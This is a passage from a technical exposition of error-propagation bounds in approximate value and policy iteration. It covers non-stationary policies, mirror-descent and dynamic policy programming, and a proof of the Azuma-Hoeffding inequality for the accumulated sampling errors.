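Subtract the two equations. The m updates shrink the difference between v_{k−m} and W by a factor of γ^m, which is negligible for a long cycle. What remains is the discounted errors, so Tv_{k−1} is within γHε of W. The first stage of the earlier proof puts v_{k−1} within Hε of V*, and one more exact update puts Tv_{k−1} within γHε of V*. Adding the two distances gives

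V* − W ≤ 2γHε = 2γε/(1−γ).

The second factor of H has gone because the proof never asks how a single greedy policy would do if the agent followed it forever. Keeping the terms with γ^m gives a bound for any cycle length:

V* − W ≤ 2γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ^m)).

With m = 1 this is the original bound. For ε = 0.01, the values are:

| Policies in the cycle | Bound at γ = 0.9 | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
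| 1 | 1.8 | 198 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| Limit | 0.18 | 1.98 |

A cycle about as long as the horizon gives most of the improvement. If m is H rounded up, the bound is at most 3.164γHε, and the planner has to store m policies instead of one.

In the chain, a cycle of two policies is enough to stop the repeated penalties. From state k, policy π_k stays once and incurs a penalty of at most 0.18. Then π_{k−1} moves the agent to state k−1, where π_k also moves, so the agent is never penalized again. But Lesner and Scherrer show that the bound is tight for every cycle length m. They replace staying with a jump m−1 states up the chain. The other policies in the cycle move the agent back down to state k, where π_k is next used and repeats the mistake. The agent is penalized every m steps instead of at every step, which gives the factor 1/(1−γ^m).

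A non-stationary policy can help even when some stationary policy is optimal. Lesner and Scherrer explain this by imagining that the problem stops after a fixed number of steps. The best policy then depends on the time left, so a planner keeps a separate greedy policy for each step. Each policy's error counts once, so the total error is proportional to H. If the cutoff is a few horizons away, ignoring later rewards changes the total value little. Cycling through a set of policies gives a similar guarantee and lets the planner choose how many to store.

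Policy iteration needs a larger change, because it has to evaluate the cycling policy as well as return it. Scherrer and Lesner give two versions. One cycles through every policy since the start, but even with exact evaluation it does not guarantee that each new policy is at least as good as the last. The other cycles through a fixed number m of policies and has the same limiting bound as value iteration with a cycle of m.

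Evaluating non-stationary policies can itself increase ε. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) considers a planner that approximates action values by a weighted sum of given features. There, ε is how badly the features can fit the values of any stationary policy. The same features might fit a cycling policy's values much worse.

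Weisz and colleagues therefore keep a stationary policy and change the update. If every action-value estimate is accurate to within ω, their algorithm changes the action in a state only when the best estimate exceeds the current action's estimate by more than 2ω, so every change improves the policy. This rule would never leave the optimal policy in the chain if it started there, whereas the ordinary greedy rule leaves it at the first tie. The loss again grows in proportion to H, but the algorithm needs about H times as much memory as ordinary policy iteration.

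### Errors placed by an adversary

Reaching 1.8 in the chain requires errors as large as allowed, with a negative error in one state and a positive one in the next, and the pair must move up the chain by one state per update. Sampling would not produce these errors, because every transition in the chain is certain and even one sample from each state-action pair would give the exact model. The example shows what can happen when one knows only that the errors are at most ε, not that sampled models behave this way.

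The proof discards the signs of the errors when it replaces each error with its largest possible size. Suppose a single state has one action, which loops back to that state. If the errors in two updates are +0.01 and −0.01, then with γ = 0.9 their combined effect is 0.009 − 0.01 = −0.001. The bound adds the sizes and gives 0.019, the same result as if both errors were positive.

Munos proves an intermediate result that keeps the signs of the errors. Apart from the effect of the starting estimate, v_k − V* lies between two discounted sums of all the errors so far. The lower sum weights the errors by the states that an optimal policy would visit, and the upper sum by the states that the planner's sequence of greedy policies would visit. Positive and negative errors can cancel in both sums, and random errors with mean zero usually would to some extent. But the weights in the upper sum depend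 on greedy policies that the planner chose using estimates affected by earlier errors, and these policies tend to head for states that those errors made look good. Munos then takes absolute values, which removes any cancellation but gives a bound that holds for every pattern of errors.

Using one maximum for all updates also ignores when each error happened. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári) treats the errors separately and shows that an old error's weight shrinks by a factor of γ with each later update. At γ = 0.9, an error from 22 updates ago has about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. At γ = 0.99, an error reaches that weight after about 229 updates. So a planner with a limited number of samples should use more of them in later updates. Farahmand and colleagues tested this on a chain of 100 states with two actions, drawing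 new samples every 20 updates and discarding the old ones. With almost the same total number of samples, batches that grew exponentially gave clearly more accurate final values than batches of equal size.

Errors that no adversary chose can still be systematic enough to cause the quadratic loss. The RL Theory lecture notes *From API to Politex* give a lower bound for a form of policy iteration that fits action values by least squares. The planner has unlimited simulation data, so its error comes only from having to give the same value to all states in a group. The policies alternate between the starting policy and one other, and the loss is proportional to H² times the error of the best possible fit. The notes also describe an algorithm that averages its estimates over updates and reduces the factor to H.

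Errors do less damage when the value estimates converge than when they keep changing. Munos shows that if the estimates converge to some v, the greedy policy for v loses at most 2H times the largest entry of |Tv − v|, which is better than 2γH²ε whenever γ is above 1/2. Value iteration with one fixed P̂ does converge, since it is exact value iteration in a slightly wrong environment. If every row of P̂ has an L1 error of at most ε_P, the largest entry of |Tv − v| is at most γHε_P/2, so the loss is at most γH²ε_P, which matches the simulation lemma's bound. Applying the general bound for changing errors to the same per-update error would give γ²H³ε_P.

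### Average errors and the states they cover

A bound on the largest error over all states is also hard to obtain in practice. Regression methods, including neural networks, usually minimise an average error over their training data, and a small average can hide a large error in a rare state. Munos therefore bounds the average loss over a distribution ν of starting states, given an average error over a distribution μ of training states. For average absolute errors of at most ε, the result is

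average loss ≤ 2γH²Cε.

The new factor C is a concentration coefficient. For each number of steps t, we divide the probability that the agent is in a given state after t steps by the probability of that state under μ, and take the largest ratio over all states and all sequences of policies. C is a weighted average of these largest ratios over t. It is small if no sequence of policies can make the agent likely to be in states that are rare in the training data.

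The two kinds of bound can differ greatly on the chain. Suppose it has 1,000 states and both ν and μ are uniform. The errors in each update affect only two states, so the average error is 0.01 × 2/1,000 = 0.00002. After t steps, the agent can reach a given state only from that state or from the t states above it, so the ratio is at most t+1. At γ = 0.9, C is therefore at most 20, and the bound on the average loss is 0.072. The actual average loss is at most 0.018, because the loss is large only from starting states just above the mistake. From the worst starting state, the loss can still reach 1.8.

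Whether C is small depends on the environment. If every action in every state led to the same next state, C would equal the number of states, and the average bound would be no better than the old one. If every policy only permuted the states, C would be 1 under uniform distributions, even though the transitions would be equally deterministic. Munos also gives a random-walk example in which the largest fitting error is 1/2 for any number of states, while the average error and the average bound both shrink in proportion to one over the number of states.

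Farahmand and colleagues weaken the requirement by basing their coefficient on the root-mean-square ratio over the training distribution instead of the largest ratio, so a high ratio in a very rare state matters less. In a chain where the policy drifts towards one end, the largest ratio approaches the number of states N, while the root-mean-square ratio approaches √N, which is about 32 for 1,000 states. For value iteration, they also consider only one policy at a time combined with the optimal one, instead of every possible sequence of policies. They add that the coefficients are generally difficult to compute.

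All these results assume that the training data cover the states that matter. The coefficients in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) are infinite when a relevant policy can reach a state that the training distribution leaves out. For episodic problems, Jamieson assumes that, for every policy and time step, the probability of reaching any state-action pair is at most C times its probability in the data. Covering only the optimal policy is not enough for this proof, because it also involves the learned policy, which may reach different states. Sampling every state-action pair from a generative model can meet the assumption, but data from an agent's own behaviour alone may not.

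## Why do mirror-descent updates average errors instead of keeping the worst one?

In the chain, each greedy policy depended only on the planner's latest estimate, so one badly placed error was enough to change it. A mirror-descent policy depends on a weighted sum of all the estimates so far. The sum keeps the sign of each error, so positive and negative errors at the same state-action pair offset each other before they can affect the policy.

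### The policy is a softmax of past estimates

The mirror-descent update maximises the estimated value minus a Kullback-Leibler penalty with weight τ plus an entropy bonus with weight κ. To solve it in one state, differentiate the objective with respect to each p(a), with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the quantity

q_k(s,a) + τ log π_{k−1}(a|s) − (τ+κ) log p(a)

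has the same value for every action. Solving for p(a) gives

π_k(a|s) ∝ π_{k−1}(a|s)^α exp(βq_k(s,a)), with α = τ/(τ+κ) and β = 1/(τ+κ),

where ∝ means equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the first policy is uniform, substituting this formula into itself repeatedly gives

π_k(a|s) ∝ exp(βs_k(s,a)), with s_k = q_k + αs_{k−1} = q_k + αq_{k−1} + α²q_{k−2} + …

This is a softmax of s_k, so each action's probability is proportional to an exponential of its score. The penalty involves only the previous policy, but that policy already depends on every earlier estimate. The memory weight α sets how fast old estimates lose influence. It is 0 without the penalty, so that only the latest estimate counts, and 1 without the entropy bonus, so that all estimates count equally.

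In the two-loop problem, one update with τ = 1 and κ = 0 gave action 1 a probability of about 60% when the planner used the final values. The two actions' values differ by 0.41, and each update adds 0.41 to the difference in s_k. After ten updates, that difference is 4.1 and action 1 has a probability of about 98%.

Kozuno and colleagues simplify their analysis by letting τ and κ shrink to zero in a fixed ratio. Then β grows without limit, and the policy picks the action with the highest s_k. A deterministic policy therefore also averages errors, as long as it is greedy for s_k rather than q_k, so the averaging does not come from the softmax's randomness. With a finite β, the loss bound grows by at most log(A)/β times a constant that depends on H.

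### One equation for all the errors

The next Bellman update needs a state value. In the deterministic limit it is

v_k = w_k − αw_{k−1}, where w_k(s) = max_a s_k(s,a).

The function w_k is on the scale of the whole sum, and subtracting αw_{k−1} brings it back to the scale of a single estimate. The j-th estimate is q_j = r + γPv_{j−1} + ε_j, so the sum is

s_k = Σ_{j=1}^{k} α^{k−j} [ r + γP(w_{j−1} − αw_{j−2}) + ε_j ].

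Almost all the w terms cancel in pairs, because each one appears with a plus sign in one update and with a minus sign and the same weight in the next. Only w_{k−1} is left:

s_k = A_k r + γPw_{k−1} + E_k,

with A_k = 1 + α + … + α^{k−1} and E_k = ε_k + αε_{k−1} + … + α^{k−1}ε_1.

This looks like a single Bellman update in which the reward is multiplied by A_k and the only error is the accumulated error E_k. A_k and E_k use the same weights, so E_k/A_k is a weighted average of the per-update errors.

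### From the accumulated error to the lost reward

Kozuno and colleagues' first lemma bounds the loss of a non-stationary policy that follows π_k for one step, then π_{k−1}, and so on back to π_0, which it follows from then on. Let W_k be that policy's true value. The proof compares both V* and W_k with w_k.

Since w_k is the largest s_k in each state, it is at least the s_k of the optimal action. Subtracting the equation for s_k from A_k times the Bellman equation for Q* gives, at the optimal action,

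A_kV* − w_k ≤ γP(A_kV* − w_{k−1}) − E_k.

Replacing A_kV* on the right by A_{k−1}V* changes the bound by at most γα^{k−1}H, because A_k and A_{k−1} differ by α^{k−1} and V* is at most H. The bracket on the right is then the left side one update earlier, so the same step applies again, k times in all. A similar argument for π_k's own action gives

w_k − A_kW_k = γP(w_{k−1} − A_kW_{k−1}) + E_k.

With rewards between 0 and 1, replacing A_k by A_{k−1} here can only raise the right side. Adding the two results and dividing by A_∞ = 1/(1−α), the limit of A_k, gives

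V* − W_k ≤ (1−α) Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} γ^j (D_j − D*_j)E_{k−j} + F_k.

Here D_jE is the average of E over the state-action pairs that the agent may be in after j steps of the non-stationary policy, and D*_jE is the same average under the optimal policy. The last term is

F_k = H [ α^k + (1−α) Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} γ^{k−j}α^j ].

It accounts for the uninformative starting estimate and fades as k grows. (Kozuno and colleagues allow rewards from −1 to 1, so their version has 2H in place of H.)

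Dividing by A_∞ is necessary because s_k sums about A_∞ estimates' worth of reward. It turns E_k into (1−α)E_k, which is an average for large k. Dividing by A_k would give an exact average at every k, but a constant divisor is simpler, and the α^k in F_k accounts for the difference. When α = 1, A_∞ is infinite, so the proof has to divide by A_k = k.

Since D_j and D*_j are both averages and the discount weights sum to at most H, the loss is at most

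2H × (the largest entry of any (1−α)|E_j|) + F_k.

With α = 0, this bound is 2Hε plus a decaying term, similar to the bound for cycling through greedy policies. With a larger α, the average error replaces the largest one.

The mirror-descent bound lets errors at the same state-action pair cancel because it combines them into E_k, with weights that depend only on α, before multiplying the result by how often the policies visit that pair. In Munos's signed bounds for greedy value iteration, each error's weight depends on the later policies, so errors of +0.01 and −0.01 at the same pair may have very different weights.

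In the chain, each state's error is +0.01 in one update and −0.01 in the next. With α = 0.9, those two errors combine to 0.009 − 0.01 = −0.001, so the accumulated error never exceeds 0.01, the size of the newest error. At γ = 0.9, the error part of the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.02, while the greedy policies in the chain lose up to 1.8. An adversary who knew that the planner used mirror descent would choose different errors.

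### A series of errors with mixed signs

Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. Action 1 earns 0.004 more than action 2 per step. The next state's value is the same for both actions, so only the rewards and errors affect the choice. Suppose also that the estimate for action 1 is exact, while the estimate for action 2 has the errors below. (They would have to come from some noisy approximation, not from sampling.) With α = 0.9 and all errors in thousandths, the first eight updates are:

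| Update | Error ε_k | Greedy choice | Accumulated error E_k | Average E_k/A_k | Mirror-descent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | Action 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Action 2 |
| 2 | −6 | Action 1 | 3.0 | 1.6 | Action 1 |
| 3 | −8 | Action 1 | −5.3 | −2.0 | Action 1 |
| 4 | +5 | Action 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Action 1 |
| 5 | +2 | Action 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | Action 1 |
| 6 | −7 | Action 1 | −5.0 | −1.1 | Action 1 |
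| 7 | +9 | Action 2 | 4.5 | 0.9 | Action 1 |
| 8 | −3 | Action 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Action 1 |

The greedy planner picks the wrong action whenever the latest error exceeds 4, while the mirror-descent planner does so only when the average error exceeds 4. The average exceeds 4 only in the first update.

After eight updates, the largest error is 0.010, the last error is −0.003, the plain average is 0.00025 and the weighted average is 0.0002. A planner that stopped after update 7 and followed the greedy policy would lose 0.004 at every step, or 0.04 in total at γ = 0.9.

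If the series repeated forever, the bound for the last greedy policy would be 1.8, because it uses only the largest error. The mirror-descent lemma gives 0.2 with α = 0 and 0.023 with α = 0.9.

### Errors that do not cancel

Now suppose action 2's error is +0.005 in every update, half the size of the largest error in the table. The accumulated error is 0.005A_k, so the average is 0.005 for every k and every α. This exceeds the reward difference of 0.004, so the mirror-descent planner picks action 2 in every update and loses 0.04. The lemma's bound here approaches 0.05. Averaging removes noise but not a constant error like this one, which can come from a systematic fitting error or from chance error in a single model that the planner never resamples.

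Bias matters only if it differs between the actions or states that the planner compares. If every state-action pair had the same error of 0.005, the averages D_jE and D*_jE would be equal and the error would drop out of the lemma. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses the same fact for a related method, in which adding a constant to all the estimated values leaves every policy unchanged.

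Even errors that eventually average out can do so slowly if they are rare and large. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) tested this in *Geometric Value Iteration* using random 5 × 5 mazes. They added an error drawn between 0 and 100 at every hundredth update and no error otherwise. With a weak Kullback-Leibler penalty, performance kept oscillating. With a stronger penalty, the planner reached the optimal policy but much more slowly. The errors average to a positive number, not zero, so the planner probably succeeded only because that average was the same everywhere.

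Kitamura and colleagues therefore make the penalty τ larger after a larger error. The bound then contains a weighted average in which the error from update j has a weight proportional to 1/τ_j, so outliers count for less. But a weight that depends on the error it multiplies can create a bias, which cannot happen with a constant α. Suppose an error is +0.09 with probability 0.1 and −0.01 with probability 0.9, so its mean is zero. Dividing each error by its own size gives +1 or −1, with a mean of −0.8. Kitamura and colleagues limit how fast the penalty can fall, and in practice they set it from a moving average of recent errors, which should weaken this bias.

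### How much memory is worth having

A larger α averages over more errors but also makes F_k shrink more slowly, because the early, poor estimates stay in the sum for longer. The table shows both effects for γ = 0.9, assuming that the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under these assumptions, the standard deviation of the weighted average is √((1−α)/(1+α)) times that of a single error.

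| Memory weight α | Updates until F_k ≤ 0.1 | Noise, same samples per update | Noise, same total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 1.00 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 468 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 900 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Values in the third column are relative to a single update's error. For the last column, the planner divides a fixed number of samples equally among the updates, so more updates make each one noisier. Values in that column are relative to the noise of one estimate that uses all the samples.

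Raising α from 0 to 0.9 takes only 19 more updates and removes most of the noise. Raising it further gains little for a fixed total number of samples. It may even gain nothing, since the table is based on the assumption that every error has the same variance for a given number of samples. Kozuno and colleagues point out that with few samples per update the value estimates v_k are noisier, which makes the next error larger. They use the entropy bonus for this reason. With α < 1 the number of updates can be of order 1/(1−α), up to a logarithm, whereas with α = 1 it has to be about H² divided by the target accuracy.

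The right α also depends on which policy the planner returns. For the non-stationary policy, Kozuno and colleagues set α = γ, so the memory is about as long as the horizon. Returning only the last policy saves storage but adds a term to their bound that depends on how much E_k changes between updates. A change of size c can add up to 2γH²(1−α)c to the loss, which is 18c when γ and α are both 0.9. They therefore set α = 1 − (1−γ)² when returning only the last policy. At γ = 0.9, this makes α 0.99 and reduces the extra term to 1.8c.

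This term and the second factor of H in the greedy bound both arise because the agent follows one policy forever. With a long memory, successive policies use nearly the same average, so following one of them forever is almost the same as switching between them. A single policy then gets much of the protection that the non-stationary policy gets from switching.

### From dynamic policy programming to a common scheme

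The idea of bounding the loss by an average error is older than this analysis. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, started from a planner that pays a relative-entropy penalty, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for moving away from a baseline policy. They then made each new policy the baseline for the next. Their algorithm stores a preference Ψ for each action and updates it by

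Ψ_{k+1} = Ψ_k − m_k + r + γPm_k + ε_k,

where m_k(s) is a softmax-weighted average of the preferences in state s, or their maximum in the deterministic limit. In that limit, the substitution Ψ_k = s_k − w_{k−1} turns this rule into the mirror-descent update with α = 1. The two policies are identical, because subtracting the same number from every action's score in a state changes nothing.

The loss after many updates is at most 2γH² times the long-run size of the average error. The constant is the same as for greedy updates, but the average replaces the maximum. In the published version, Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2012) write that they know of no earlier bound of this kind. They argue that it suits sampling errors in particular. However many samples each update uses, a few updates will have unusually large errors, and a bound that uses the maximum depends entirely on those few. If the errors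 are independent with mean zero, the average tends to zero and the policy becomes optimal, whereas the greedy bound stays at 2γH² times the largest possible error. They add that independence is unnecessary, and that martingale differences are enough. (The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality turns this remark into a bound on E_k after a finite number of updates.)

The 2010 version also has experiments on three problems with about 2,500 states each, γ = 0.995 and 100,000 samples per state-action pair. The losses, averaged over 50 runs, were:

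| Problem | Dynamic policy programming | Best Q-learning variant | Value iteration in an estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with long jumps | 0.05 | 4.08 | 16.60 |
| Combination lock | 0.20 | 18.18 | 69.33 |
| Grid world | 0.32 | 1.46 | 5.67 |

Q-learning is a standard method that moves each action value a little towards a new sampled estimate. The differences are large, but the experiment limited every method to 30 or 60 seconds of computing time, so some of the advantage may come from updates that take less computation rather than from averaging.

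Azar, Munos and colleagues applied a similar idea to Q-learning itself in *Speedy Q-Learning* (2011). As Kozuno and colleagues note, their algorithm is also a special case of mirror descent without the entropy bonus. Let Q_k = s_k/k be the plain average of the first k estimates, and let T̂Q be the sampled Bellman update of Q. The equation for s_k with α = 1 then becomes

Q_{k+1} = (k/(k+1)) Q_k + (1/(k+1)) [ kT̂Q_k − (k−1)T̂Q_{k−1} ].

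Ordinary Q-learning with the same step size has only T̂Q_k in the bracket, so its average includes many updates computed from old, poor values. The extra term, (k−1)(T̂Q_k − T̂Q_{k−1}), corrects for this by carrying the latest improvement into the whole average. Both parts use the same new samples.

Speedy Q-learning needs on the order of H⁴ log(SA)/e² updates to find action values within e of optimal with high probability. The corresponding guarantee for dynamic policy programming grows with H⁶. Kozuno and colleagues tested mirror descent (α = 1, one sample per update) against Q-learning on 100 random problems at γ = 0.9. Mirror descent needed up to ten times fewer samples to come within 0.001 of optimal.

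Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, put these algorithms into one scheme and showed that the Kullback-Leibler penalty is what makes them average. For α = 1, their bound on the loss of the last policy, as Kitamura and colleagues restate it, is

(2H/k) × ( largest entry of |ε_1 + … + ε_k| + 2q_max + γτ log A ),

where q_max is the largest estimated action value. This combines the average error with a single factor of H, and the planner needs to keep only one policy. The other two terms fade in proportion to 1/k. A stronger penalty makes the last of them larger, which is the cost of moving slowly. With an entropy bonus as well, Vieillard and colleagues' bound still grew with H², and Kozuno and colleagues later tightened it.

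### Evaluating each policy before updating it

The methods so far apply one Bellman update between policy updates. Policy mirror descent, which Lan analysed in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and Xiao in a 2022 paper, instead estimates the long-run value of the current policy first. It is to policy iteration what mirror-descent value iteration is to value iteration. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, write the update as

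π_{k+1}(·|s) = argmax_p { η Σ_a p(a)Q^{π_k}(s,a) − D(p, π_k(·|s)) },

where η is the step size and D is a measure of distance between policies. If D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and η is constant, the new policy is a softmax of η(Q^{π_0} + … + Q^{π_k}), so the method again sums everything it has estimated. With other distances the sum may be incomplete. With the squared distance, for example, the update adds ηQ^{π_k} to the old probabilities and projects the result back onto valid ones. An action whose probability reaches zero then keeps no record of how far below zero its sum would have gone.

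According to Li and Wei, Lan and Xiao proved that with exact evaluation the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k for any constant step size. Xiao also showed that it shrinks exponentially if the step sizes grow geometrically, and Johnson and colleagues showed that it shrinks by a factor of γ per update if the step sizes adapt to the current policy. *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024) describes how mirror descent becomes ordinary policy iteration in the limit of ever weaker penalties.

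Growing step sizes also shorten the memory. If each step is 1/γ times the last, older evaluations have relative weights of γ, γ² and so on, just as with a memory weight of α = γ. If the steps grow much faster, the policy depends almost entirely on the latest evaluation, and earlier errors can cancel little of that evaluation's error.

The usual bounds for inexact evaluation do not rely on errors cancelling. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) assumes that every evaluation is within a fixed distance of the truth. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) shows how these errors accumulate in a method that refines its value estimate gradually. If each evaluation step has an error of at most δ, each update multiplies the estimate's distance from V* by at most γ and adds up to 3δ, plus a term for the distance penalty.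 Suitably growing step sizes make the penalty terms vanish, but the bound still levels off at 3δ/(1−γ), or 0.3 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. This bound covers the error in the value estimate, but not any further loss from acting on it.

When the planner evaluates each policy fully in an estimated model, δ can already contain a factor of H, by the simulation lemma. But each full evaluation starts from scratch, so an earlier error can affect later evaluations only by changing the policy.

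The floor of 3δ/(1−γ) comes from adding up the sizes of the errors, so it stays the same even when errors of opposite sign cancel. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a constant step size, the update sums the evaluation errors in its exponent, just as E_k sums per-update errors. If the evaluation errors have mean zero given the earlier policies, the worst-case bounds are probably too pessimistic.

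## How does the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bound the accumulated error?

Averaging reduces errors only if they tend to cancel. Errors from fresh samples do, even though the size of each one depends on earlier ones. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives a high-probability bound on the remaining average error. For mirror-descent updates, this bound is √(1−α) times the bound on the error of a single update, or about a third of it when α = 0.9. With this inequality alone, the analysis requires on the order of SAH⁴/e² samples for a policy within e of optimal, H times as many as necessary.

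### Dependent errors with mean zero

Suppose the planner draws M new next states y_1, …, y_M from every state-action pair in update k, and let P̂_k be the estimate from these samples alone. The per-update error is then

ε_k(s,a) = γ(P̂_k−P)v_{k−1}(s,a) = (γ/M) Σ_{m=1}^{M} [ v_{k−1}(y_m) − Pv_{k−1}(s,a) ].

Each update's error depends on v_{k−1}, which the planner computed from earlier samples, so the errors of different updates are not independent. In loop 1 of the two-loop problem, where the true continuation probability is 0.90, the estimated value after the first update is exactly 1. If the second update's samples give a probability of 0.93, the error is 0.9 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.027 and the new estimate is 1.837 instead of 1.81. If they give 0.87, the new estimate is 1.783. The third error is 0.9(p̂ − 0.90) times the new estimate, so for the same p̂ it is 3% larger in the first case than in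 the second. But the new p̂ is 0.90 on average in both cases, so the third error has mean zero.

This is like betting on a fair coin. The gambler can choose each stake after seeing the earlier tosses, so the size of the next win or loss depends on the past, but the next toss is fair whatever the stake. Here v_{k−1} corresponds to the stake and the new samples to the toss.

To state this precisely, we need a record of what is known at each step. A filtration is a sequence of such records, F_0 ⊆ F_1 ⊆ F_2 ⊆ …, where F_i contains everything that one can work out from the first i observations. (Formally, each F_i is a σ-algebra, a collection of events.) The terms X_1, X_2, … are martingale differences if F_i determines X_i and

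E[X_i | F_{i−1}] = 0 for every i.

Their running total is called a martingale. Its expected next value, given the record so far, is always its current value.

Kozuno and colleagues extend the record after every sample rather than after every update. The record determines v_{k−1} before the planner draws y_m, and the expected value of v_{k−1}(y_m) is Pv_{k−1}(s,a) by definition, so each bracket in the formula for ε_k is a martingale difference. If the planner reused old samples, v_{k−1} would depend on them and the argument would fail.

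The errors in the chain that defeats greedy updates do not meet this condition, because their expected values given the past are not zero.

Martingale differences are also uncorrelated. For i < j, the record F_{j−1} already determines X_i, so

E[X_iX_j] = E[ X_i E[X_j | F_{j−1}] ] = 0.

The variance of the accumulated error is then a weighted sum of the errors' variances, as it is for independent errors. This justifies treating the errors as uncorrelated when comparing memory weights, at least with fresh samples. Their variances may still differ, because each depends on the current value estimate.

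### The inequality and where it came from

Let X_1, …, X_n be martingale differences. Suppose that, given the record F_{i−1}, the next term X_i always lies in an interval of width c_i, where c_i is a fixed number. Then for every r > 0,

Pr(X_1 + … + X_n ≥ r) ≤ exp( −2r² / (c_1² + … + c_n²) ).

The same bound holds for the probability that the sum is −r or less, so the probability that its absolute value reaches r is at most twice as large. It is often easier to fix a failure probability p and solve for r. With probability at least 1−p,

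X_1 + … + X_n < √( ½(c_1² + … + c_n²) log(1/p) ).

For 10,000 fair bets of one unit each, every c_i is 2. The gambler could win 10,000 units, but with probability at least 99.9% the total is below 372. This bound is fairly close to the normal approximation, which gives 309.

Wassily Hoeffding proved the inequality in 1963 for sums of independent bounded variables and then discussed sums of dependent ones. Azuma (1967), in *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables*, extended it to martingale differences. Azuma wanted to know when weighted averages of such terms converge to zero, and one of the sums in the paper is

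a_n x_1 + a_{n−1} x_2 + … + a_1 x_n.

With a_i = α^{i−1} and x_i = ε_i, the weighted sum is the accumulated error E_n. Azuma proved that this sum divided by the total weight converges to zero with probability one if the total weight grows fast enough compared with log n and no single weight is too large a share of it. Equal weights (α = 1) meet these conditions. For α < 1, the total weight never exceeds 1/(1−α), so the conditions fail and the weighted average error usually keeps fluctuating.

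Vieillard and colleagues make the same distinction in *Leverage the Average*, where the average error vanishes without an entropy bonus but not with one. In their small experiment, the version with only the Kullback-Leibler penalty converged, while ordinary value iteration did not.

### The proof

The proof replaces the sum by an exponential, which turns it into a product, and then bounds one factor at a time. Let t be any positive number. The sum is at least r exactly when its exponential with factor t is at least e^{tr}. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative variable is at least L is no more than its mean divided by L. This gives

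Pr(X_1 + … + X_n ≥ r) ≤ e^{−tr} E[ e^{t(X_1 + … + X_n)} ].

If the terms were independent, the expectation would split into n separate factors. For martingale differences we condition on the record instead. F_{n−1} determines every term except the last, so

E[ e^{t(X_1 + … + X_n)} ] = E[ e^{t(X_1 + … + X_{n−1})} · E[ e^{tX_n} | F_{n−1} ] ].

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the inner expectation. If X has mean zero and lies in an interval [a,b] of width c, then

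E[e^{tX}] ≤ e^{t²c²/8}.

To prove the lemma, note that an exponential curve between a and b lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

e^{tX} ≤ ((b−X)/c) e^{ta} + ((X−a)/c) e^{tb}.

Take expectations, using E[X] = 0, and write u = −a/c and λ = tc. The right side becomes e^{h(λ)}, where

h(λ) = −uλ + log(1 − u + ue^λ).

Both h and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative is z(1−z), which is at most 1/4 because z = ue^λ/(1 − u + ue^λ) lies between 0 and 1. By Taylor's theorem, h(λ) ≤ λ²/8 = t²c²/8, which proves the lemma.

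Applied to the last term, the lemma gives a factor of at most exp(t²c_n²/8). This number does not depend on the past, so we can take it outside the outer expectation. The same step then works for X_{n−1}, X_{n−2} and so on. Writing C = c_1² + … + c_n², we get

Pr(X_1 + … + X_n ≥ r) ≤ exp(−tr + t²C/8).

The right side is smallest at t = 4r/C, where it equals exp(−2r²/C).

The final bound is the same as for independent terms, even though these terms are dependent. The interval [a,b] may also move from step to step in response to earlier samples, provided its width stays within the fixed limit. This freedom to move matters because the centre Pv_{k−1}(s,a) changes with every update.

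*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) includes this proof and compares the result with the central limit theorem. The exponent is exactly right for fair coin tosses, but it is too weak for lopsided bets with a small variance because the proof uses only the width of the interval.

### From single samples to the accumulated error

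For a fixed update k and a fixed pair (s,a), the accumulated error is

E_k(s,a) = (γ/M) Σ_{j=1}^{k} α^{k−j} Σ_{m=1}^{M} [ v_{j−1}(y_{j,m}) − Pv_{j−1}(s,a) ],

where y_{j,m} is the m-th next state that the planner draws from this pair in update j. This is a sum of kM martingale differences, and their weights depend only on α, γ, M and the number of updates since the sample.

Kozuno and colleagues fix k, apply the inequality to the terms that make up E_k, and repeat this for every k. They do not apply it directly to the sequence E_1, E_2, … because that sequence is not a martingale when α < 1. Since E_k = ε_k + αE_{k−1}, the expected value of E_k given the earlier errors is αE_{k−1}, not E_{k−1}.

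To find the width of each term, we first have to bound the value estimates. The planner computes v_k = w_k − αw_{k−1}, where w_k is the highest s_k in each state. Both terms can be close to HA_∞, which is 100 when α = γ = 0.9, so it isn't obvious that v_k stays below 10. But Kozuno and colleagues show that

q_k(s, π_{k−1}(s)) ≤ v_k(s) ≤ q_k(s, π_k(s)).

For the upper limit, take the action that π_k chooses. Its s_k equals w_k, its s_{k−1} is at most w_{k−1}, and s_k − αs_{k−1} = q_k. The lower limit follows in the same way from the action that π_{k−1} chooses. So v_k lies between two of the estimated action values q_k. If v_{k−1} is at most H in absolute value, then q_k = r + γP̂_kv_{k−1} is at most 1 + γH = H, and so is v_k. The first estimate is zero, so the bound holds for all of them. (Vieillard and colleagues assume a bound of this kind for their result without an entropy bonus, and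 note that a planner can enforce it by clipping its estimates.)

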